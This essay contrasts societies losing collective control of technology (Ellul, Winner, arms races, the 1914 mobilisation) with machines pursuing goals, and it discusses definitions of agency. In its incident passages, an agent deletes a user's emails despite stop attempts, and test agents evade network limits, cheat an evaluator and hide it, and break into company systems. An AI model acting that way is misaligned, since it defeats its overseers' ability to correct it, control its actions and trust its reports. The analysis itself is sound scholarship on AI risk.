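# Technology out of collective control and machines that pursue their own goals

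## Two meanings of technology being out of control

People who call a technology "out of control" can mean two things. Some mean that a whole system of machines, habits and institutions follows a course that no person or group chose or can now change. This condition can be called system-level autonomy, and its best-known theorists are the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Others mean that a particular machine selects its actions to bring about some outcome and may keep going when people try to stop it. This is called artifact-level goal pursuit, and most current warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are about it.

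A city that can no longer do without cars is an everyday example of system-level autonomy. Suppose that households bought cars because they were convenient. Shops and employers then moved to cheap land beside the main roads, where customers and staff could park. Bus companies lost passengers and cut routes, which gave the remaining passengers a reason to buy cars too. After a few decades, a resident without a car struggles to reach a job or a supermarket. People took each of these steps deliberately, usually for sensible reasons, but no council or anyone else chose the overall result. The city is a sociotechnical system, meaning machines together with the people, methods, organisations and rules that make them work. Petrol stations, parking rules and mortgages on suburban houses are as much a part of it as the cars, so removing only the cars would strand people without restoring the older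 city.

The machine case is more recent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, had connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and told it to confirm with her before acting. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds of her emails anyway and continued despite repeated attempts to stop it remotely, until she intervened physically. Yue described "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026).

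Yue's explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), was that the program lost her instruction during "context compaction", a step in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more. She shut it down from the computer that hosted it. The program was temporarily out of her control, but if it had lost her instruction, it was not necessarily defying her.

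A later episode comes closer to resistance. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, communicated across test runs that the company meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the individual steps. The brief comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

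These reports use the word "agent" in two senses. In the AI industry, an agent is a general-purpose AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or using websites) with little or no human oversight. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it roughly this way. In philosophy, an agent is anything whose behaviour can be explained by its goals and its information about how to reach them. OpenClaw is an agent in the industry's sense. Whether such a program is also an agent in the philosophical sense depends on further tests.

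### What control consists of

To control a technology, people must be able to choose its purpose, foresee the results of using it, and correct it when those results are bad. For a single machine, correction means changing it, retraining it or switching it off, even when this goes against what it is doing. Control fails at different steps in the examples of the city and the email program.

In the city, the choice of the end fails first. Each buyer chose a car, but no one was responsible for choosing a car-dependent city, and no one who disliked the idea could refuse it on behalf of the rest. Foresight fails in part. A planner may well see the result coming, but an individual buyer has little reason to consider it, since one car more or less makes no difference. Correction then fails because no one is in a position to carry it out. Cars don't resist being replaced, and engineers know how to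 lay tram lines. But a shop that moves back to the centre before its customers do loses money, and so does a tram company that opens before people have moved near the stops. The residents lack collective steering, the ability of people acting together to choose a technology's direction and to reverse that choice. "Cannot change" is a matter of degree here. A determined and well-funded city government could undo a good deal of the dependence, and the case for system-level autonomy depends partly on how often that happens.

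Yue, by contrast, chose the goal. She set the program to work on her own inbox and could have chosen not to. She did not foresee what it would do, because she expected it to ask first. Her attempts to correct it failed too, but only when she made them from a distance. OpenAI's staff likewise chose the tests and their goals, and did not foresee how the agents would pursue them. People eventually stopped that activity.

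Correction fails in both kinds of case, but for different reasons. In the city, other people are the obstacle, because of their investments, their habits and the penalty for being the first to change. When a machine pursues a goal, its own behaviour can be the obstacle, even if everyone concerned agrees that it should stop. A working off switch removes the second obstacle but not the first.

There are also different kinds of control over a machine, and more of one can mean less of another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point four kinds distinguished by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the machine follows orders exactly, which is dangerous when the orders are careless and impossible when the order is "Disobey me". Under implicit control, it applies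 some common sense to the command. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on its estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Each step from explicit to delegated control protects the user more from badly worded orders but reduces their power to predict and direct what the machine does. Under delegated control, people have also handed over the choice of goals, and they may have done so willingly, without any machine having worked against them.

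A related idea is alignment, which means that an AI's goals and behaviour are those its designers or users want. Uuk and colleagues point out that an AI perfectly aligned with its developer would stay controllable, but that good enough safeguards might also let a developer keep control of a misaligned one. It also matters whose wishes the AI follows. If every company in an industry had an AI perfectly aligned with that company, the industry could still take a course that none of them wanted, just as drivers who each control their own car can produce a traffic jam.

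### Official definitions

Official documents now use both senses, though they give most of their space to machines that pursue their own goals. The clearest statement of the two together is in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". A footnote distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people across society come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important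 functions, which weakens their control.

Active loss of control is artifact-level goal pursuit, or a severe form of it. Passive loss of control is closely related to system-level autonomy. The 2025 edition gives the fuller account of how passive loss would happen. People delegate important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose to. As in the car-dependent city, every participant acts reasonably, but the group ends up with an outcome it did not choose.

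Passive loss of control, as both editions describe it, is narrower than Ellul and Winner's subject because it requires AI systems to which people have given decisions. Ellul and Winner were writing about factories, roads and bureaucracies, which take no decisions of their own. The 2026 edition also develops the idea little, referring readers to a chapter on human autonomy that is largely about individuals. In one study it cites, for example, clinicians' unaided detection of tumours was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI support. That decline is harmful, but a society of alert, independent-minded people could still be unable to steer its technology together. The 2025 edition acknowledged that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study", and Uuk and colleagues, who assess 19 recent experiments for evidence of loss of control, exclude passive and delegated pathways.

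European regulators are concerned with people losing control of the machine itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the Code's definition, which begins with "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Those words alone could cover both senses, since people might be unable to shut down a model because hospitals and banks had come to depend on it. But the sources of risk that the Code goes on to list are all things a model might do, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. The list does not include dependence or competition between firms. The word "systemic"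 does not cover them either, because the EU uses it for models with a high impact on society, judged by such things as the computing power used to train them and their number of users, and not for risks that lie in the social system around a model.

California's law is narrower still. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refer to "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give loss of control as an example, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists an AI's ability to evade the control of its developer or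 user among the dangerous capabilities that the law singles out. The harm in question is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Loss of control here means that a machine escapes the control of someone who was supposed to be in charge of it. A developer that fully controls its AI, but that competition pushes to act in ways society would reject, has not lost control in this sense.

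The UN panel's definition belongs in the same group. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about its brief on the OpenAI incident, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an autonomous AI system.

The definitions set different thresholds. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which control would be extremely costly or impossible to regain. They distinguish this from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems, so Yue's deleted emails would not count. Even a loss of control that severe need not end in catastrophe. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* draws an analogy with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The worst outcome people have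 in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether outcomes that severe are plausible.

### Why the distinction matters

Sceptics about AI risk often argue that intelligent people have warned for generations that technology was escaping human control, and that societies adapted, passed laws and carried on. They conclude that warnings about AI belong to the same tradition and should be discounted in the same way.

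Defenders of the case for AI risk reply that the older warnings were about a different problem. Ellul and Winner worried about society losing control of its own technology. The defenders argue that steam engines and cars never chose actions to bring about an outcome, so failed predictions about them are weak evidence about machines that do. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked losing control to AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that events are now bearing out arguments that were once theoretical, though it grants that the incidents so far have done no significant damage.

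Experts disagree about how to interpret the incidents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that OpenAI's system did what its builders had set it up to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts become the logical route when agents are given a fixed goal, no legitimate options and weak rules. They see this as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and want the company held liable. They also object to the panel's wording, which they think shifts blame from the company to its product. The panel's experts accept part of this argument. In their press release, they describe overlooked cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson, but they are more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

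The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. Tucker and colleagues explain what happened by citing a goal and the available ways of reaching it, which is how one explains an agent's behaviour, and a company can be negligent in building a machine that pursues goals. Their reading also doesn't make the incident a case of system-level autonomy, because liability only helps if courts and legislatures can still change what companies do, which believers in system-level autonomy doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* addresses how far the machines went, using the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as this one did, and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

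Sceptics say the old fears proved wrong, but that depends on which fear they mean. Someone stranded in a car-dependent city might say that the warnings about system-level autonomy came true long ago and that people got used to the result. Defenders, however, cannot claim that every early alarm was about system-level autonomy. Bengio and colleagues trace worries about losing control of intelligent machines back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, at the beginnings of computing.

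Defenders often draw on both senses in making their case. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, first charges that AI agents have acted dangerously and against instructions, which is a claim about machines. He then says that the companies building them admit the risk and yet "say they are locked in a race", which is a claim about a system that nobody steers. Anyone who uses the race to explain why the machines will keep getting more dangerous is relying on a premise of the older kind, so the record of the older warnings is relevant to their argument.

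## A technological system that nobody steers

The race that Bengio described, in which AI companies feel unable to slow down, is a small example of what Ellul had claimed about technology in general decades before. In *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French ten years earlier, Ellul argued that the entire technical world had grown beyond anyone's power to direct it. "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided," he wrote in the last chapter. Such sentences have given him a reputation as a doomsayer. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls that reputation unjust and superficial, because his other writings and his spiritual commitments put the apparent pessimism in context. His argument about society doesn't depend on his temperament, however, and it starts from an unusually broad definition of "technique".

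### What Ellul meant by technique

For Ellul, a technique is any operation carried out by a set method to reach a particular end, such as striking a flint to get a spark. Modern technique, in the singular, is the whole body of methods, whatever the activity, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for the stage of development their society has reached. Machines are only one part of it, and his chapters cover propaganda, vocational guidance, sport and medicine as well as industry and the state. Critics find the definition far too broad. Winner defends it in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) because English speakers now use "technology" just as loosely, though he has doubts about "absolute efficiency".

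People have always had techniques, and *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) summarises Ellul's account of what changed. In earlier societies people used techniques in limited areas of life, made little effort to perfect them and rarely learned them from distant neighbours. They fitted their methods to a way of life that they valued on other grounds. Then, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, five things coincided: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to be reorganised, and a clear intention to apply technique. Ellul regards this as chance. He claims that people can't now leave the technological society, not that they were bound to enter it.

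He identifies six characteristics of modern technique. One is automatism, which means that once engineers or managers have measured the options, the most efficient one is adopted without anyone deciding it, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. The person doing the measuring becomes little more than "a device for recording effects and results". People mostly welcome the outcome because efficient methods help armies win wars and factories make more goods.

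Self-augmentation means that each technical advance creates problems, usually several, that only further technique can solve, so the growth of technique speeds up. A document that Winner discusses for another purpose illustrates this. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses evaluated the American bombing of North Vietnam up to July 1966 and found that it had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. They recommended a barrier of advanced sensors and weapons across the demilitarised zone, and proposed to keep improving it because they expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it too.

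Monism, the translator's word for Ellul's *unicité*, means that all these methods form one whole, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Ellul argued, for example, that researchers had to develop the atomic bomb before nuclear power because its technical problems came earlier than those of industrial power. He therefore rejected the common view that governments should have developed nuclear energy without the bomb. His example is weaker than he suggests, because physicists in Chicago ran a controlled reactor in 1942, before anyone had a bomb, although their work was part of the bomb programme.

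Ellul argues that this whole came about because techniques made other techniques necessary. More productive machines were of little use without new commercial methods to sell their output. Mass production and consumption drew people into cities, where officials then needed town planning and residents needed mass amusement to make life tolerable. Universalism is Ellul's term for the spread of technique over the whole globe and into every part of life, including art, until the differences between civilisations are superficial.

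The sixth characteristic, autonomy, results from the other five, and Heystee separates two claims within it. Practical autonomy means that technical development drives economic, political and social change, and not the reverse. For example, Ellul explains workers' move to the cities mainly by the technical problem of how to distribute and consume a factory's larger output efficiently, and treats the factory owners' desire to get rich as secondary. Moral autonomy means that people no longer accept any standard from outside technique as a reason against a technical choice. If someone objects that an efficient method is cruel or ugly, those in charge still regard only technical criteria as relevant.

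A technology can have practical autonomy without moral autonomy. A society might, for example, be unable to stop a technology that nearly everyone in it deplores. If moral autonomy were complete, hardly anyone would deplore it.

On Heystee's account, Ellul's claim that technical work is automatic is true by definition, because work counts as technical in Ellul's sense only to the extent that nobody makes a meaningful choice in it. Ellul's further claim that such work now determines nearly everything important could turn out to be false. He supports it mostly with what Winner calls "an endless barrage of examples", which doesn't show how many cases went the other way.

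### The charge of reification

Ellul also writes about technique as if it were alive. He says it "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". Critics call this reification (treating an abstraction as a thing) and anthropomorphism (treating it as a person). Winner answers the charge of reification by saying that social scientists reify "society", "family" and "bureaucracy" all the time and could hardly discuss anything large without doing so. He accepts that Ellul's technique is anthropomorphic but thinks this is the point, because the image of a living technique conveys Ellul's view that people have put so much of their lives into methods, machines and organisations that they now have to move in step with them.

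That explains why Ellul chose the image, but not how anyone could check it. Heystee is more help here. Technique, on Heystee's reading, has no separate existence: there are only people practising it and machines carrying it out. Heystee therefore tries to restate Ellul's claims as claims about people performing technical operations, and admits that this becomes harder on reaching autonomy. The admission is awkward, since autonomy is the claim in dispute. Anyone who believes in system-level autonomy ought to be able to say which people do what, and why the result escapes all of them. (Whether a whole system could still have goals is a separate question.)

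### Winner's three failed beliefs

Winner is less committed than Ellul. He uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every idea that technology is somehow out of human control, collects such ideas from novelists, physicists and political theorists, and asks what truth there is in each. He says that a reasonable answer to whether technology really is out of control can address only one specific version of the idea at a time. He also finds the history of the word "autonomous" telling. To be autonomous is to govern oneself, and for Immanuel Kant the will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives itself. People who call technology autonomous are denying that human will governs it from outside, as one would expect it to.

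He argues that experience with modern technology has undermined three ordinary beliefs. The oldest is that people know best what they themselves have made. Aristotle thought master craftsmen were wise because they could explain the reasons for what they did. In a modern society, each specialist understands one segment and knows little about the rest, and most people are helpless when something they rely on breaks down.

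Weapons systems, motorways and communications networks seem to expand by their own momentum, even though people believe they firmly control what they make. New inventions have consequences that nobody intended, and engineers have had to add another layer of technology, for "command and control", just to coordinate the networks they already had.

Winner argues that technologies favour some ends and destroy others, and rejects the belief that technology is a neutral tool that does good or harm depending on its user. The machinery of the industrial age, for example, was not neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. People inside large technical systems also tend to redefine their goals to suit what the system can do, and lose part of the original goal as a result.

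Of these failures, ignorance of how a technology works and bias in its effects can help explain why people lose control of it, but neither amounts to losing control. A government can regulate reactors whose physics few of its ministers understand, as long as it can get advice and enforce its decisions. A motorway favours drivers, but a council that built it for that purpose has got what it wanted.

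Winner also distinguishes three complaints about technology out of control. The first is about a process of change, in which an expanding scientific technology transforms more and more of the human world. The second is about large technical systems that appear to operate and grow by themselves, beyond human intervention. The third is about individuals, dwarfed by complex apparatus that they must use to survive. A resident of the car-dependent city could reasonably make all three complaints, but only the second bears directly on whether anybody is steering. A dictator may have ordered the rapid change that bewilders everyone else, and a person can feel dwarfed by a railway that a minister firmly controls.

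### Conditions that a system could fail

To find out whether a particular system really is beyond anyone's steering, one needs conditions that it might not meet. Three can stand in for the general thesis:

- Nobody chose the system's overall course.
- Replacing the people in charge would not change that course.
- Attempts to change it fail.

A system has to meet all of these conditions. Nobody chooses the course of a path that walkers wear across a field, but the farmer can plough it up in a morning. A dictator's weapons programme may survive every attempt to stop it, then end the day a successor cancels it. Some practices continue only through neglect, because nobody has seriously tried to change them. The last condition also needs a period of time attached, since a city might be unable to shed its dependence on cars in five years but able to do it in forty.

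Karl Marx would have said that the people in charge of the industrial system of his day did control it. Winner credits him with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, because he described the factory as a mechanical monster and the workers as its living appendages. But Marx thought the monster had a master, the capitalist, "in whose brain the machinery and his monopoly of it are inseparably united". In his view, owners had gained the control that workers had lost. He expected that after a revolution, freely associated people would regulate production by a settled plan.

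Winner contrasts this with a view he finds in Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. In this view, members of an elite have "a comfortable seat for the ride", but they don't steer, and any other elite would have to follow the same course.

If Marx is right, therefore, people who take over the factories can run them for different ends, while Ellul would expect little to change. Ellul said it hardly made any difference whether those who hoped to subordinate technique to human purposes were Communists. The Soviet Union is a poor test of this disagreement because its planners wanted industrial output at least as badly as their capitalist rivals did. If their factories resembled Western ones, we can infer little from that about what owners with other aims could have achieved.

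Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy in *Pentagon Capitalism*, made a more practical objection. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. He thought that talk of a Frankenstein weapons system discourages people from acting, and that they would do better to identify the top decision-makers and how they exercise control. The idea that technology is out of control can also serve as an excuse, as when Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, blamed the extent of the regime's crimes partly on modern technology.

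Winner rejects Speer's excuse and concedes that objections like Melman's make "a great deal of sense". He defends his approach as a deliberately one-sided way of raising questions that discussions of politics usually ignore. A stronger reply is that people, even just two of them, can be captives of one another without anyone being in charge.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies are developing the same technology. Each must choose to be careful or go fast without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting everything it cares about, including safety.

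| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

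Neither developer chose the race, which resulted from each choosing its own speed. Replacing A's director makes no difference if the successor faces the same payoffs. A successor who cared much more about safety might be careful regardless, but B would still go fast, and would now get a payoff of 4. Changing the outcome this way would require putting such people in charge of both companies. Exchanging promises also fails, because each developer still gains by breaking its promise, whether or not the other keeps its own. This also answers Melman. Each developer is indeed the captive of other people, but those people run the other developer and are captives too, so naming the decision-makers on both sides would free neither.

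A regulator could make both developers careful by imposing a large enough fine, *p*, on any developer that goes fast. Against a careful rival, going fast now brings 4 − *p* and being careful brings 3. Against a fast rival, going fast brings 2 − *p* and being careful brings 1. In both cases, being careful is better if *p* is more than 1. With a fine of 1.5, for example, a developer that goes fast gets 2.5 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 0.5 instead of 1 if its rival is fast. Both are therefore careful, each gets 3, and the regulator never collects the fine. With a fine below 1, both would still go fast. Both developers have reason to ask for a fine above 1, because it moves them from 2 to 3.

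Developers can sometimes stay careful without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. The first developer to go fast gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in each round afterward. It can expect to lose overall if it expects, on average, more than one later round. The arrangement fails if a single fast round is enough to win the market permanently, or if neither developer can tell what the other is doing.

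A race of this kind is beyond control only as long as nobody can impose a large enough penalty or maintain an arrangement with the same effect. Ellul would doubt that anyone can impose the penalty, partly because the regulator must have power over both developers, while technique, in his account, spans rival states. If A and B are in different countries, each government may fear that fining its own company will hand the lead to the other country. The governments then face the same payoffs as the companies, and fining governments requires an authority above them. Heystee points to the competition between foreign powers in computing and cyberwarfare as a sign of how far technique now extends.

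Moral autonomy would make things worse. The developers in the example still prefer the careful outcome, which is why they would welcome a fine. If people came to judge outcomes by speed and efficiency alone, they might value the careful outcome at 1.5 instead of 3. They would then have no reason to want the fine, and nobody would try to change course.

Ellul's remaining reason is weaker. In his last chapter, he rejects the remedies that people were proposing. Communists trusted that history would turn technical development into freedom, and humanists such as the philosopher Henri Bergson wanted to master it by adding "soul". Ellul thought both were out of touch with reality. Technicians proposed new machines to help people cope with existing ones, or a scientific inquiry into what human ends should be, and he regarded these as more technique. He could say the same of inspectors, audits and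 fines. But a fine of 1.5 changes what both developers do, even if it counts as technique. To show that the race is out of control, Ellul would have to show that governments cannot impose such a fine, and one can check that case by case.

The example also differs from Ellul's account of causes. The developers move fast because of what they could gain or lose against a competitor, an ordinary economic motive. Heystee, applying Ellul's view to AI, says that image recognition and language processing grew out of the need to handle ever larger quantities of data, not out of curiosity or financial incentives. One can reject that claim and still think that a race is out of everyone's control, because system-level autonomy doesn't depend on the participants' motives.

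### The German mobilisation of 1914

Winner describes a ruler who apparently could not stop a system he had set going himself. On 1 August 1914, after Russia had failed to respond to a German ultimatum, Kaiser Wilhelm II declared a general mobilisation. This set off the Schlieffen plan, which the German military had been preparing in various forms since 1892. It called for a war on two fronts, beginning with a swift strike in the west.

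The scale of the operation helps to explain what happened next. Winner, drawing on the historian Barbara Tuchman, reports that the army had to call up, equip and transport two million men. Just one of the forty corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. The planners had even fixed how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

Later that day the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might be willing to keep France neutral. He summoned his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, and ordered him to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible. The arrangements had taken a year of intricate work, and if the Kaiser insisted on taking the whole army east, he would lead "a disorganized mob of armed men" with no supplies.

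Winner concludes that the Kaiser's first order was in practice irreversible. But he also reports, in one sentence, that Tuchman points to evidence that the plan could have been halted. He sets this aside because it was no comfort to the Kaiser, who knew how to start the mechanism but not how to stop it.

That sentence greatly changes what the case can prove. If the army could have halted, the Kaiser's attempt failed because Moltke refused and the Kaiser didn't know enough to overrule him. Moltke would probably have given another emperor the same answer, but a different chief of staff might have agreed to halt. So the outcome may well have depended on who was in charge. This closely fits Melman's description, since the Kaiser was the captive of another man. People also chose the course. Staff officers had designed the plan over many years, and the Kaiser started it. One might say that nobody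 chose the wider European war, but the system would then have to include the other powers and their armies, and Winner's account deals only with Germany's.

Moltke's answer is also more about the danger of changing the plan than about whether it could be changed. He was saying that a sudden change would leave Germany without an army ready for battle while it still had to face Russia. The German railways did not resist correction the way a machine pursuing a goal might. Germany was in the position of the careful developer who gets 1 when its rival is fast. Stopping alone can be ruinous even where everyone would benefit from stopping together, so perhaps no general would have dared to halt the plan, even if he physically could have.

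The Kaiser also had too little time. He could not get what he wanted within a few hours and with no alternative that Moltke would accept, but the general staff could have prepared a way to stop or turn east during the previous 22 years. Winner grants that such failures are fairly rare and that people can usually solve them in principle. He takes little comfort from this, because with modern weapons one unremedied lapse might be the last. Some lapses also happen in systems that are not hard to stop. He writes that during the Vietnam War, an air strike destroyed a diplomatic peace feeler because the military had programmed the strike weeks in advance and no one remembered to cancel it.

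## A machine that pursues goals and resists correction

The air strike in Winner's example followed its schedule, but a homing torpedo adjusts to its target. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, and nobody on the submarine has to do anything. Most people would say that the torpedo is trying to hit the ship, but not that a schedule is trying to do anything. Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to define this difference, and they disagree about what counts as trying.

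### Definitions of goal pursuit

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, so that the same terms would fit animals and machines. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that depends on negative feedback, in which a machine detects how far it is from its target and acts to reduce the difference. One of their examples was a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. An acoustic torpedo can compare the sound reaching its left and right sides and keep turning toward the louder side until the noise comes from straight ahead. A thermostat uses a simpler form of negative feedback to control temperature.

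This definition excludes a clock, which runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. It also excludes a gun, which a person can use for a purpose but which doesn't correct its own aim. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the snake gets no further signal for correcting the strike once it has begun.

The definition includes many simple devices, such as the float valve that keeps a cistern from overflowing. It also identifies a machine's target only by what the machine detects. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw German acoustic torpedoes away from their propellers. Under this feedback-based definition, a torpedo that chased a noisemaker was working perfectly because its target was noise, even though its designers had wanted it to hit ships. AI designers face the same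 gap between what a machine pursues and what they meant it to pursue.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. People can work from its physics, or from its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because that is what alarm clocks are for. They can also assume that the thing has beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what is sensible given them. Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively in this third way really does have beliefs and goals.

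Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its electronics, but a decent player can expect it to take an undefended queen. At the other extreme, Dennett imagines someone saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already in the right place. This predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly but adds nothing to what everyone already knew. Describing a thing by its goals can be more or less useful, so on this view goal pursuit comes in degrees. It may also seem to vary with the observer, since a being that could track every transistor would never need to mention the chess program's goals. Dennett answers that such a being would miss a real pattern shared by chess programs with quite different electronics.

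However, a description in terms of goals can fit a thing by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. An observer could accurately describe the rock as minimising the flow of water, but the rock would behave the same way if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The paper therefore defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

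They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose it chooses right. An experimenter then runs many more trials with the cheese on the left in most of them, so the mouse can learn of the change. If the mouse starts choosing left, it had been choosing right to get the cheese.

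The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter moved the cheese once, in secret, even a determined mouse would still go right.

The test classifies a thermostat differently depending on whether the process that created it is included. Suppose an engineer alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat much of AI in the same way. In reinforcement learning, developers train a program by rewarding it for good results. The training process adapts when actions have different effects, but the finished program usually doesn't, because the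 developers have stopped changing it. They think this result usefully shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

### Four machines compared

These definitions don't cover which machines could be dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define agency as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals" and attribute the danger to agency combined with great capability. They suggest making an AI safer by confining its knowledge to one field, restricting what it can act on, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. This implies that a dangerous AI would have goals, broad knowledge and a wide range of possible actions, and would be able to plan far ahead.

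The machine would also need a goal that conflicts with what people want. Bengio and Cohen's group describe two ways this could happen. Developers may specify the goal badly, leaving loopholes like those in a carelessly drafted law. Or they may specify it well, but the AI may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training and testing and different behaviour in use.

The table applies each account to four machines. The language-model agent is a program like OpenClaw, in which an AI trained on text chooses each step.

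| | Feedback toward a target | Intentional stance | Causal test, for the machine alone | Knowledge, actions and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Yes | Adds almost nothing | Fails | One temperature, one switch, no planning |
| **Homing torpedo** | Yes | Adds a little | Fails | Sound, steering, little or no planning |
| **Chess program** | Loosely | Adds a great deal | Passes if it calculates from rules that people can change | Chess, moves on a board, planning many moves ahead |
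| **Language-model agent** | Yes | Adds a great deal | Passes for changes it can detect | Many subjects, anything its tools can reach, plans of many steps |

The torpedo fails the causal test even though it adjusts constantly. It responds to changes in the ship's position, but not to changes in the effects of its own steering. If a mechanic connected the rudder backwards, the torpedo would detect the ship on its left, turn right, and keep turning the wrong way. A chess program that calculates its moves from the rules can adapt when the effects of its moves change. If someone changed the rules so that knights moved like bishops, it would play differently straight away. A program that had only memorised good replies to positions in ordinary chess would need retraining.

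Language-model agents often notice when an action no longer works and try another, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did when they ran into network restrictions. The causal test checks for this kind of adaptation, which happened during the task as well as during training.

Someone could still describe the same program as failing the test. The numbers inside a language model usually stay fixed while people use it, so on this description it already contains a response to every possible text and never changes its policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a general objection of this kind. The test separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanisms", such as the rule by which it chooses, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism. Two people can therefore write down essentially the same causal model and get different answers about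 whether it contains an agent. The test also assumes that some of the variables represent what the agent values, and it is still theoretical and hard to apply to a real system.

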